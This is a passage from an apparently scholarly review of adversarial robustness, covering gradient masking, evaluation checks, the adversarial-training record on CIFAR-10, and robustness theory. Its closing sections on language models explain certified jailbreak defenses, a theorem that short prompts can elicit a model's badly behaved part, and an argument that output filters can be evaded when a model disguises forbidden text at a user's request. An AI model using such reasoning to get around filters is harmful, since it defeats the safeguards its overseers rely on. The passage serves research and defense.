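| The same, worked out on a copy that takes a plain average of the predictions | 32.6% |
| Also averaging over the noise | 27.5% |
| Also tuning the steps, the number of runs averaged and the loss | 11.3% |

All of these techniques were at least four years old. The biggest drop came from replacing the combining rule, which required someone to inspect the defense and guess which part was causing trouble.

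### Long chains and learned masking

Gradients vanish or explode because the chain rule multiplies slopes. If a defense processes an image 50 times and each pass halves the slope, about $10^{-15}$ of it is left at the end. If each pass doubles the slope, it grows by a factor of about $10^{15}$. PixelDefend's image-cleaning step is a chain like this, which is partly why its inventors dismissed attacks on the whole system. Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in for the chain, as they had for rounding.

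An attacker can also search only among images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits among the images that Defense-GAN's own generative model can produce, which a perfect version of the defense would not have altered. The real version finds the closest digit only approximately, so it altered some of them. The researchers therefore had to use a stand-in, which only partly worked. Part of Defense-GAN's remaining robustness thus seems to come from the inexactness of its search.

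A network can also develop gradient masking during training, without a designed obstacle. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied an ImageNet classifier trained on one-step attacks. Training rewards a low loss on those attacks, which a network can achieve by becoming robust or by curving its loss so sharply around each image that a single step goes in a useless direction. This classifier had mostly learned to curve its loss. A one-step attack computed on the classifier itself caused errors on 26.6% of images, while the same attack computed on a different, undefended network caused errors on 36.3%. Adding a small random step before the gradient step was enough to get past the sharp curvature and make the attack much stronger.

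This case also shows why gradient size isn't a reliable check. The masked network's gradients were larger on average than an ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), but they pointed the wrong way for a step of any useful length.

### Tests that reveal masking

The most useful tests compare attackers. An attacker with more knowledge, more steps or more freedom can always copy a weaker attacker, so it should never do worse. If it does, the stronger attack is probably broken. Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. list several such comparisons.

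An attack with many steps should lower accuracy more than an attack with one. But on a speech task, Sabre's published accuracy was 83.6% with no attack, 91.2% under a one-step attack and 95.7% under a twenty-step attack, so the attacks had apparently made the model more accurate. GPT-4 identified the problem without the code when Carlini gave it a screenshot of the paper and the checklist from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

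A white-box attack uses the model's internals, so it should beat a black-box attack, which doesn't. The paper that introduced thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy under its own white-box attack but 67% on images altered to fool another network, so its own results contained evidence against its claim. A fair test needs a black-box method that doesn't use gradients. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes one, called SPSA. It moves every pixel slightly up or down at random, compares the loss with that of the opposite move, and averages many such comparisons to estimate the slope. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a model that passes this test, since projected gradient descent, a white-box attack, lowered its accuracy to 61.1% and SPSA lowered it only to 64.9%.

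An attack that can change a picture without limit should always succeed. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, they can turn any picture into the same solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Yet Sabre's paper reported about 93% accuracy at that limit. Raising the limit also shouldn't make an attack less successful, though *Busting the Paper Ballot* found that it did for one of its networks.

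Random search shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on about a hundred images. *Keep It Real* (2025) varies this test by replacing an image-compression defense's gradient with random noise. The attack did about as well as before, so the real gradient had given it almost no useful information.

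Finally, if doubling the number of steps makes an attack more successful, the tester stopped too early. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) examines a defense that penalizes large raw scores in training. The defense kept 70.6% accuracy on digits under an attack with default settings, but 5.0% after the researchers used more steps, larger steps and more restarts. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) found a similar problem in a related defense, whose developers had used 20 steps by default. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually stop improving within 1,000 steps, though they know of a case that needed a million. They point out that hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

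### Checking the attack itself

Pintor and colleagues turned some of these ideas into automatic checks on the attack. Their software raises a flag if:

- the gradient is zero or the computer can't calculate it;
- tiny random changes to the image shift the loss by 10% or more;
- the attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later image that isn't one;
- the attack was still making progress in its last ten steps;
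- the attack fools the stand-in model but not the real one;
- an attack with no limit on the change fails.

The third flag detects a bug that the researchers found in the projected gradient descent code of four widely used attack libraries. They ran the checks on seven defenses that had seemed to keep between 32% and 95% accuracy under attack. Every original evaluation raised at least one flag. After the researchers fixed the problems, none of the seven defenses kept more than 9%. An undefended network and an adversarially trained one, both tested properly, raised no flags.

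False alarms are possible, however. Pintor and colleagues also tested six more recent models, and the unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images for each. They call those evaluations unreliable, which seems fair, but the failures show only that the attack got stuck. A better attack might not lower the accuracy by much.

A more direct check is to plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) keep all of a defended network except its last layer, which they retrain to separate images well inside the allowed range from images on its edge. This guarantees that an adversarial example exists. They then run the attack originally used to test the defense on the modified network. If the attack misses the planted error, its failure on the real defense is little evidence that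 the defense is robust. The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defenses failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. The original attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" found the planted error only 60% of the time.

Bugs can also make a defense look weaker than it is. The first re-evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" accidentally allowed changes up to ten times the limit, and one of the defense's inventors found the mistake. The attackers now save their altered images and check them with a separate program.

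Some newer defense papers include checks of this kind. *DRIFT* (2025) reports the size of the defense's gradients and compares them with slopes measured by making small changes to the image. This rules out zero or miscalculated gradients. It wouldn't catch the masking that Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found, where the gradient was correct at the image but misleading a short distance away. *DRIFT* also uses a stand-in and averaging, which is better evidence.

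### Errors that have nothing to do with gradients

A combination of weak defenses can also look strong when testers examine each part separately. If three detectors each catch 90% of attacks and their misses are independent, only one attack in a thousand should get past all three. But an attacker can target all three at once. When He et al. did this with three CIFAR-10 detectors, the average change they had to make to an image rose only from 0.11 to 0.18. The misses weren't independent either. Depending on the pair, 18% to 96% of the images made to evade one detector also evaded another.

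Secrecy can also make a weak defense look strong. One ICLR defense randomly transformed images, and its inventors thought it worked largely because attackers couldn't see the random choices. A defense can legitimately keep fresh random numbers secret, but attackers got around these by averaging over many possible choices. A fixed secret protects even less, because attackers can work it out. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense that always adds the same hidden numbers to a network's output. An attacker can find them by subtracting the output they expected from the output they got.

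Testing a defense with the same attack it was trained on also exaggerates its robustness, as happened with the ImageNet classifier trained on one-step attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn that this is true even if the attack was once the strongest available, because the defense has since been tuned against it.

### Eight warning signs

Many of the tests above depend on gradients and pixel limits, which don't transfer directly to other systems. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, concludes that no single procedure for detecting gradient masking yet covers fixed models, random ones, models that handle several kinds of input, and agents. But a reader can look for the underlying mistakes in a paper on any kind of model, though none of these mistakes proves that a defense is weak. Carlini and colleagues say that a useless defense could satisfy every item on their own, longer checklist,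 and that some of the strongest defenses fail at least one.

1. Static attacks. Every attack in the paper is older than the defense, and the testers didn't adapt any of them to it.
2. A weak attack budget. Success was still rising when the testers stopped adding steps, queries, restarts or hours, or the paper doesn't report how success changes with effort.
3. A blocked search. The defense removes or scrambles the feedback that the attack relies on, such as gradients, scores or consistent answers, and the testers tried no method that works without it.
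4. Results in the wrong order. An attacker with more knowledge, more attempts or more freedom does worse than one with less, or an attacker with no limits still fails.
5. Secrecy. The claim holds only if attackers don't know how the defense works, and the defender couldn't quickly replace the secret after a leak.
6. Stacked components tested separately. The paper gives a success rate for each filter or layer but includes no attack aimed at all of them together.
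7. Training on known attacks only. The attacks in the final test are the ones the developers trained on, or close variants.
8. An unchecked attack. The testers don't show that their attack works on the same system with the defense switched off or deliberately weakened.

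## The slow rise of adversarial training on a fixed benchmark

Adversarial training is the method behind nearly every vision defense that survived re-evaluation. Researchers have tested it for nine years on the same small photographs with the same limit on pixel changes, so its record shows how fast robustness improves when the method is sound and the benchmark stays fixed.

### Training against the attack

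Ordinary training looks for network settings $\theta$ that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image with the worst version of it that an attacker could make:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|d\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+d, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change $d$ that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average of those worst losses. If that average were close to zero, almost no allowed change to these images would fool the network, whatever method the attacker used to find it.

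On CIFAR-10, one training step went like this:

1. Take a batch of training photographs with their correct labels.
2. Move each photograph to a random point within the limit, so that no pixel value is more than 8 (out of 255) from the original.
3. Hold $\theta$ fixed and run seven steps of projected gradient descent, each moving every pixel value by 2.
4. Run the altered photographs through the network and compute how the loss, measured against the original labels, changes with $\theta$.
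5. Adjust $\theta$ slightly to reduce that loss, throw the altered photographs away, and take the next batch.

By the time a photograph comes up again in training, the network has changed and the attack starts from a new random point, so the network never has a fixed set of attacks to memorize.

Step 4 treats the altered photograph as fixed, even though a different $\theta$ would have led to a different attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

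The method takes a lot of compute. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculated the compute for a later version with ten attack steps. Each training step takes as much compute as running the batch through the network 27 times, compared with about 3 times for ordinary training.

Adversarial training also needs large networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against the full attack, some learned to put every image in the same category, though the same networks could learn the task well from unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network with the 45.8% result had layers ten times wider than the standard design.

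### Why it held up

Most of the broken defenses added a step between the image and the answer, such as rounding or a random transformation, that interfered with the attack. Adversarial training changes only the weights of an ordinary classifier, so an attacker can follow the classifier's gradients directly.

Gradient masking can still develop during training if the training attack is weak. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step attacks at the full perturbation limit had no robustness against projected gradient descent. Masking is harder against a seven-step attack from a random start, because the gradients would have to be misleading at every step.

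Later tests support this. AutoAttack took less than 2 points off the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for their CIFAR-10 network.

AutoAttack's results for adversarially trained networks also seem close to accurate. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) combined 17 attacks and ran them on leading CIFAR-10 models. Three adversarially trained networks had accuracies 0.10 to 0.16 points lower than under AutoAttack. The drop was 0.99 points for a model that mixes a robust network with an ordinary one.

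### The record from 2017 to 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. The table gives the best CIFAR-10 result at the end of each year against attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255. The last column covers only models whose entries mention no images beyond CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs.

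| Year | Best robust accuracy | Added training images | Best with no added images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.0% | None | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | Extra photographs | 53.1% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | Extra photographs | 57.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | Extra photographs | 57.7% |
| 2022 | 66.6% (no new record) | Extra photographs | 58.0% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 50 million generated images | 58.0% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 300 million generated images | 58.1% |
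| 2025 | 75.0% (not on RobustBench) | 50 million generated images | No later entry |

Bartoldson and colleagues set the 2024 record. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, gives the 2025 figure as 74.97% in most places and 74.94% in one table. No published result from 2026 seems to be higher.

Some defenses appeared to set records until they were tested with attacks designed for them. In 2021, a defense that added a new kind of layer to an adversarially trained network scored 71.3% on AutoAttack, which would have stood as the record until 2024. Images altered to fool the original network cut the defense's score to 64.2%, below the original network's 66.6%.

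MeanSparse, a 2024 add-on that suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals, had a similar history. Adding it to Bartoldson and colleagues' network raised the score to 75.3%, but an attack that used a smooth stand-in for the add-on lowered the score to 73.1%, slightly below the network's score without it. The same thing happened with a second CIFAR-10 network and one for CIFAR-100, a harder version of the benchmark with 100 categories.

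This matters for ImageNet, where the usual perturbation limit is 4/255. The record robust accuracy there was 59.6% in mid-2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the current best as 62.1%, for a network with MeanSparse added, but that figure comes from AutoAttack alone. The three adaptive attacks on MeanSparse lowered robust accuracy by 2.2 to 3.1 points. A similar drop would put the ImageNet figure between 59% and 60%, close to the mid-2024 record.

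| Benchmark | Limit | Best reported robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.0% | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.1% | 82.5% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The last two columns show how much accuracy on unaltered images models lose in exchange for robustness. On CIFAR-10 this loss has shrunk, with robust models classifying an average of 87.0% of unaltered images correctly among those published in 2019 and 91.4% among those from 2024. On the harder benchmarks the loss is still more than 12 points.

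### Where the gains came from

CIFAR-10 robust accuracy rose by about 31 points between 2017 and 2025. One can trace most of the rise by comparing RobustBench entries that share a network design.

The first 13 points came mainly from better ways of running adversarial training. The 2017 network was a WideResNet-34-10. By 2020, the same design reached 56.2% without added images, helped by changes such as a loss that balances robustness against ordinary accuracy. A larger network, WideResNet-70-16, reached 57.1%.

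The next 13 or 14 points came mostly from more training images. These are results for WideResNet-70-16 alone:

- no added images, 57.1% (2020);
- extra photographs, 65.9% (2020);
- 1 million generated images, 64.2% (2021);
- 100 million generated images, 66.1% (2021);
- 50 million generated images of higher quality, 70.7% (2023).

The training recipes also changed a little between these entries, but Wu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the same network for the same time on different mixtures of real and generated images. With only the original photographs, the network kept 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step attack. It kept 73.8% with 90% generated images and 73.6% with only generated images.

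Without added images, the best result rose by only one point between 2020 and 2024, from 57.1% to 58.1%, while researchers kept publishing new variations. This is the clearest plateau in the record, and it fits theoretical results on how much data robust learning needs.

The last 4 points came from larger networks, longer training and a newer design. In each of three pairs of entries with matching data, moving from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 makes the network about seven times larger but adds only roughly 3 points. Redesigning the WideResNet added 0.4 points in 2023.

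Wu and colleagues switched to a vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and learns how they relate. Their smaller transformer has a third as many parameters as WideResNet-70-16 and scored 0.6 points higher after the same number of passes through the data. Training their larger one five times longer raised its score from 72.2% to 75.0%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that small changes to the design and training recipe made a significant difference on ImageNet too. The most important change was replacing the step that cuts a picture into patches with a few convolutional layers.

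Part of the improvement also came from using the same compute better. Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. With the same compute used to train the 2023 WideResNet-70-16, they trained a network less than a third of its size that scored 0.9 points higher.

### How much more compute would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether the problem was just a lack of scale. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured with FID, a score that falls to zero when generated images match real ones statistically. Then they fitted a formula to the loss:

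$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E'$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. $B'$ and $E'$ depend on image quality. The formula predicted the results for two image sets that the researchers left out when fitting the quality terms.

For their best image generator, with an FID of 1.65, the fitted values come to

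$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{7.53}{D^{0.23}} + 0.561$$

They also found that robust accuracy is close to $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$, where $L$ is the loss. Training a network of 200 million parameters on 640 million images takes about $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The first two terms of the loss are then 0.068 and 0.071, so the loss is 0.700 and the predicted robust accuracy is 73.3%. The record network used about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations and reached 73.7%.

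If developers always choose the best balance of $N$ and $D$, the part of the loss that they can still remove shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.117. Ten times more compute therefore removes about 24% of it. Carrying the calculation forward gives:

| Training compute (operations) | Predicted robust accuracy | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 73.3% | |
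| $10^{22}$ | 75.7% | 2.5 points |
| $10^{23}$ | 77.6% | 1.9 points |
| $10^{24}$ | 79.1% | 1.4 points |
| $10^{25}$ | 80.2% | 1.1 points |
| Unlimited | 83.7% | |

These predictions are for a 40-step attack, and AutoAttack usually lowers the score by about another point. Still, the first gain in the table agrees well with experiments. Bartoldson and colleagues' record network used roughly seven times as much compute as their smaller one and scored 2.1 points higher, or about 2.5 points for a tenfold increase in compute. Wu and colleagues' best transformer used about 16 times as much computing time as their smaller one and scored 3.7 points higher, or about 3 points for a tenfold increase.

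Improving the generated images would help more than adding compute. With a perfect generator, the formula predicts 77.8% at $10^{21}$ operations, a gain of 4.5 points. Getting the same gain with the existing generator would take about a hundred times more compute.

The projection that CIFAR-10 robustness will level off near 90% comes from the ceiling with a perfect generator, which is 89.8%. Getting close to that ceiling would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Both numbers are rough extrapolations, because $10^{30}$ operations is about a billion times the compute they used for any single network, and a second formula fitted to their runs implies a ceiling of about 87%. All these estimates also assume this kind of network and training, and Wu and colleagues' transformer already did better than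 the record WideResNet with lower-quality images and fewer unique ones.

### Would people do better?

A ceiling below 100% might mean that the method is flawed or that some of the altered images are impossible to classify. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had used to fool their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to label them.

On average, people labeled about 64% of these images correctly and GPT-4 labeled 44% correctly. Assuming people would get all the other 7,371 test images right, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, very close to the projected ceiling. The attack had changed some images so much that they showed something else, such as a horse that now looked like a different animal.

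Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid because too few of the four labelers could identify the original subject. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong category. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human average from 90.5% to 96.5%.

The study was small, and the match between 89.8% and 90.5% may be partly luck. The labelers were colleagues, and they mislabeled more than a tenth of these images before any alteration, so the attack didn't cause all their errors. The comparison also favors people, because nobody designed the changes to fool them.

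The benchmark seems to contain some unfair questions, and an attack on a more robust network may well produce more of them, but they explain only a small part of the shortfall. On the valid images, the best network of 2024 was still 17 points behind people.

### Changes outside the training limit

A network trained on changes of up to 8/255 learns to resist exactly those changes. When Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at other limits, accuracy was the same or better at smaller ones, but on handwritten digits it dropped sharply soon after the attacker exceeded the training limit.

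Another common threat model caps the total change (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) at 0.5. An attacker could change a single pixel value by the full 0.5, about sixteen times the 8/255 limit. Training a network only on small changes across the whole image does not expose it to large changes in a few places.

*Auto-ART* found an average gap of 23.5 points between general robustness and robustness under the worst type of limit on image changes, across ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Researchers who want good results under both limits usually train a separate network for each. Wu and colleagues did this and reported 75.0% with the 8/255 limit per pixel and 86.1% with the cap on total change, which allows only a weaker attack. RobustBench ranks the two kinds of model on separate lists.

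A real attacker can choose which type of change to use, rotate the picture, put a sticker on an object, or do something no one thought to train against. The 75% record is a network's accuracy against one carefully defined attacker, so it probably overstates how well the network would do against a real one.

### Plateau, slow climb or lost interest

The record rose by about 7 points a year between 2017 and 2020, but by less than 2 points a year between 2020 and 2025. In 2025, an attacker could still succeed on a quarter of test images by making changes that people can barely see.

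The slowdown is partly due to a loss of interest. The RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 has 18 models published in 2019, 25 from 2020, 23 from 2021, 17 from 2022, 4 from 2023 and 10 from 2024. As of April 2026 it had none from 2025 or 2026, and Bunzel found the same in July. The list exaggerates the decline, since it omits Wu and colleagues' network, which would rank first. But recent papers on adversarial training also tend to have goals other than raising the benchmark score. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) tries to stop a low-compute form of adversarial training from suddenly failing, and its small networks reach 50.5%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests an add-on using small networks and WideResNet-34-10, the design from 2017.

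Lost interest can't explain the slowdown before 2025, however. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers published dozens of models, generated hundreds of millions of images and greatly increased their compute, but the record rose by only 8 points. At current rates, another tenfold increase in compute would probably raise the record to about 77%. Progress has plateaued, though a well-funded team could almost certainly set a new record. The lack of improvement since 2025 is weaker evidence of a plateau, because hardly anyone seems to have tried.

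## What theory says about the limits of robustness

The slow progress on CIFAR-10 might reflect a limit on all methods, or only the limits of the methods people have tried. Since 2018 researchers have proved several theorems relevant to this question, first about image classifiers and later about language models. Each theorem assumes a simplified version of the data, the attacker or the defense, so what it implies about real systems depends on how well those assumptions fit.

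### Robustness can need more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task with two kinds of picture, each made of $d$ pixel values. One kind is a fixed pattern plus random noise, and the other is the negative of that pattern plus random noise. In a large picture, the noise can be much larger than the pattern at any single pixel.

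A classifier can still reach 99% accuracy after one labeled example, simply by using that example as its weights. The weights are mostly noise, which cancels out on an ordinary picture but adds up under the one-step attack from Goodfellow and colleagues. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. The number of examples needed for robustness against changes of up to $\epsilon$ per pixel then satisfies

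$$\frac{c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, no learning method of any kind does much better than guessing. The square root of $d$ is 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 388 for a standard ImageNet one, so the larger pictures need roughly seven times as many examples.

Pictures whose pixels are all either black or white are an exception. A classifier can undo small changes by rounding each pixel to the nearer value, so it needs no extra data. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which helps explain why robustness on MNIST came early.

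Photographs are more complicated than either task, but experiments on them are consistent with the theorem. A CIFAR-10 network that Schmidt and colleagues trained on attacks had 47% robust accuracy on test images, about 50 points lower than on its training images. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect a plateau when the training set stays fixed, and results without added images did level off. More data removes the obstacle, so the theorem doesn't imply a permanent plateau. It also may not fully explain the plateau on CIFAR-10. If an image generator learns only from the benchmark's 50,000 photographs, the generator and the classifier together are one learning method with 50,000 examples. Any gain from the generated images then shows that earlier methods had not reached the theorem's limit, because they were not making full use of the photographs they had.

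### Accuracy and robustness can conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem that unlimited data doesn't solve. In the paper's task, one strong feature matches the correct label 95% of the time. Thousands of weak features are each shifted toward the correct label by a tiny amount $\eta$, with much larger noise.

Averaging 3,072 weak features with $\eta = 0.054$ gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each feature by $2\eta$, or about 0.11, reverses their correlation with the label, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. The strong feature takes the values 1 and −1, so the same shift hardly affects it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

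The theorem covers everything in between. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$, a classifier with accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

This conflict comes from the data, which Tsipras and colleagues constructed so that no classifier could be both robust and very accurate. Photographs may not have this property. People recognize objects accurately and hardly notice changes of this size, so some robust and accurate way of classifying photographs seems to exist. Robust networks have also given up less accuracy on CIFAR-10 as training has improved, which would be surprising if the conflict were unavoidable.

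### Errors close to most images

Geometry gives another reason to expect trouble. Imagine that each image is a point with $d$ coordinates, every one drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and that a classifier gets 1% of the points wrong. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a bell-curve variable falls below $z$. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a standard theorem in probability, implies that the share of points within distance $r$ of an error is at least

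$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.01) + r\right)$$

For any classifier that gets 1% of points from a standard Gaussian wrong, at least half of all points lie within 2.33 of an error, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33. With 3,072 coordinates, a typical point is about 55 from the center, so the attacker has to move it by only about 4% of that distance. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in 10 billion raises the distance in this bound from 2.33 to only 6.36.

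*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) lists a geometric result by Fawzi and colleagues among the proofs that classifiers can't be invulnerable. But the bell-curve calculation applies to every classifier, including a person. If photographs followed a bell curve, people who mislabel 1% of them would be about as easy to fool as a network with the same error rate. People evidently aren't that easy to fool, so the calculation shows how a plateau could arise, but not that real photographs cause one.

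### A guarantee from random noise

The same bell-curve arithmetic can work for the defender. Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much protection this gives. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the top answer has probability at least $p_A$, and every other answer has probability at most $p_B$, then no change smaller than

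$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result. Here the size of a change is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, at least 90% of noisy copies come out as "cat", and at most 10% come out as anything else. Then $R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$. An attack that moves the image also moves its noisy copies. After a move of 0.5, the old and new distributions of copies still overlap enough that at least 61% must come out as "cat". At 0.64 this minimum falls to 50%, and the guarantee ends. Raising $p_A$ to 99% extends the radius only to 1.16.

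The proof assumes nothing about the network inside, so a cleverer attack can't break it, unlike the defenses that failed re-evaluation. One small risk remains. A computer can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, and Cohen and colleagues accepted a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. They used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet. Their best results there were:

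| Guaranteed radius | Correct with a guarantee | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small compared with the usual ImageNet benchmark, which lets an attacker change each of 150,528 pixel values by 4/255, a total of 6.1 on this scale. If every value changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.5 covers changes of at most a third of one brightness step. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone. Larger radii therefore require either networks that cope better with noise or methods that use more information about the network.

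### Guarantees for text

Text has no natural equivalent of a small pixel change, so a certified text defense has to choose which edits to cover. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, chose added tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. In its simplest form it works like this:

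1. Run the filter on the full prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again.
3. Repeat until 20 tokens are gone.
4. Block the prompt if the filter flagged any version.

The defense erases up to 20 tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request, so the defense blocks the altered prompt whenever the filter flags the original. With Llama 2 as the filter, this guarantee covered 92% of harmful test requests, and the defense let through 97% of safe ones.

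Covering more kinds of edit quickly becomes expensive. For a prompt of 100 tokens, up to 20 of them in each added block, the growth rates that Kumar and colleagues give work out roughly as follows:

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 2,000 |
| In two blocks anywhere | 4 million |
| Scattered, up to 20 in total | More than $10^{20}$ |

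None of these covers an attacker who rewrites the request, because erasing parts of the rewritten request may not recover a version that the filter flags. The guarantee also depends on the filter, which missed the other 8% of harmful requests even without an attack.

Newer methods apply smoothing to text. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, certify a model's behavior when an attacker changes a limited number of tokens. On Llama-3, their method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyzes the guarantees of smoothing defenses in general and proposes a smoothing defense that works on closed models. Certificates like these could improve for years without making rewritten requests any less likely to succeed,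 so progress on them is weak evidence of progress against jailbreaks in general.

### Behavior that training leaves possible

The theorems about language models mostly concern whether a successful attack exists. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. The badly behaved part has weight $\alpha$, which safety training makes tiny. As the model processes a prompt, the weights shift toward whichever part better predicts the text. Let $\beta$ measure how strongly a typical sentence from the badly behaved part favors that part. A prompt then exists that brings the model's behavior within $\varepsilon$ of the bad part's, and its length in sentences is

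$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

With $\alpha$ at one in a billion, $\beta = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the prompt needs about 5 sentences. If training makes the bad part another billion times rarer, it needs about 9. In experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\beta$ was between 5 and 20. They also found signs that safety training raises $\beta$ while lowering $\alpha$. The higher $\beta$ would partly cancel the benefit of the lower $\alpha$.

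If its assumptions hold, the formula predicts severely diminishing returns from training that only makes bad behavior rarer. It assumes that part of the model stays badly behaved whatever the prompt, and that the weights shift as it describes. Training a model to become more cautious as a conversation turns suspicious would break that pattern. The experiments also tested traits such as agreeableness, but a model that takes on a bad persona doesn't necessarily give correct instructions for something dangerous. The theorem doesn't cover separate filters, and a short jailbreak prompt may still take a long time to find.

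### Why no filter can be complete

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give two reasons why a filter on a model's output can't catch everything. The first comes from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly judge every program by what it will do. So no filter can block all malicious code while allowing all other code. They acknowledge that this doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite.

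Their other argument applies to outputs of limited length. Suppose a model can disguise its output in any reversible way a user asks for, and the filter checks only the output. Let A be a permitted text and C a forbidden one. If the user has told the model to swap A and C, then A delivers the content of C, so a complete filter has to block A too. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so the filter must block everything or nothing.

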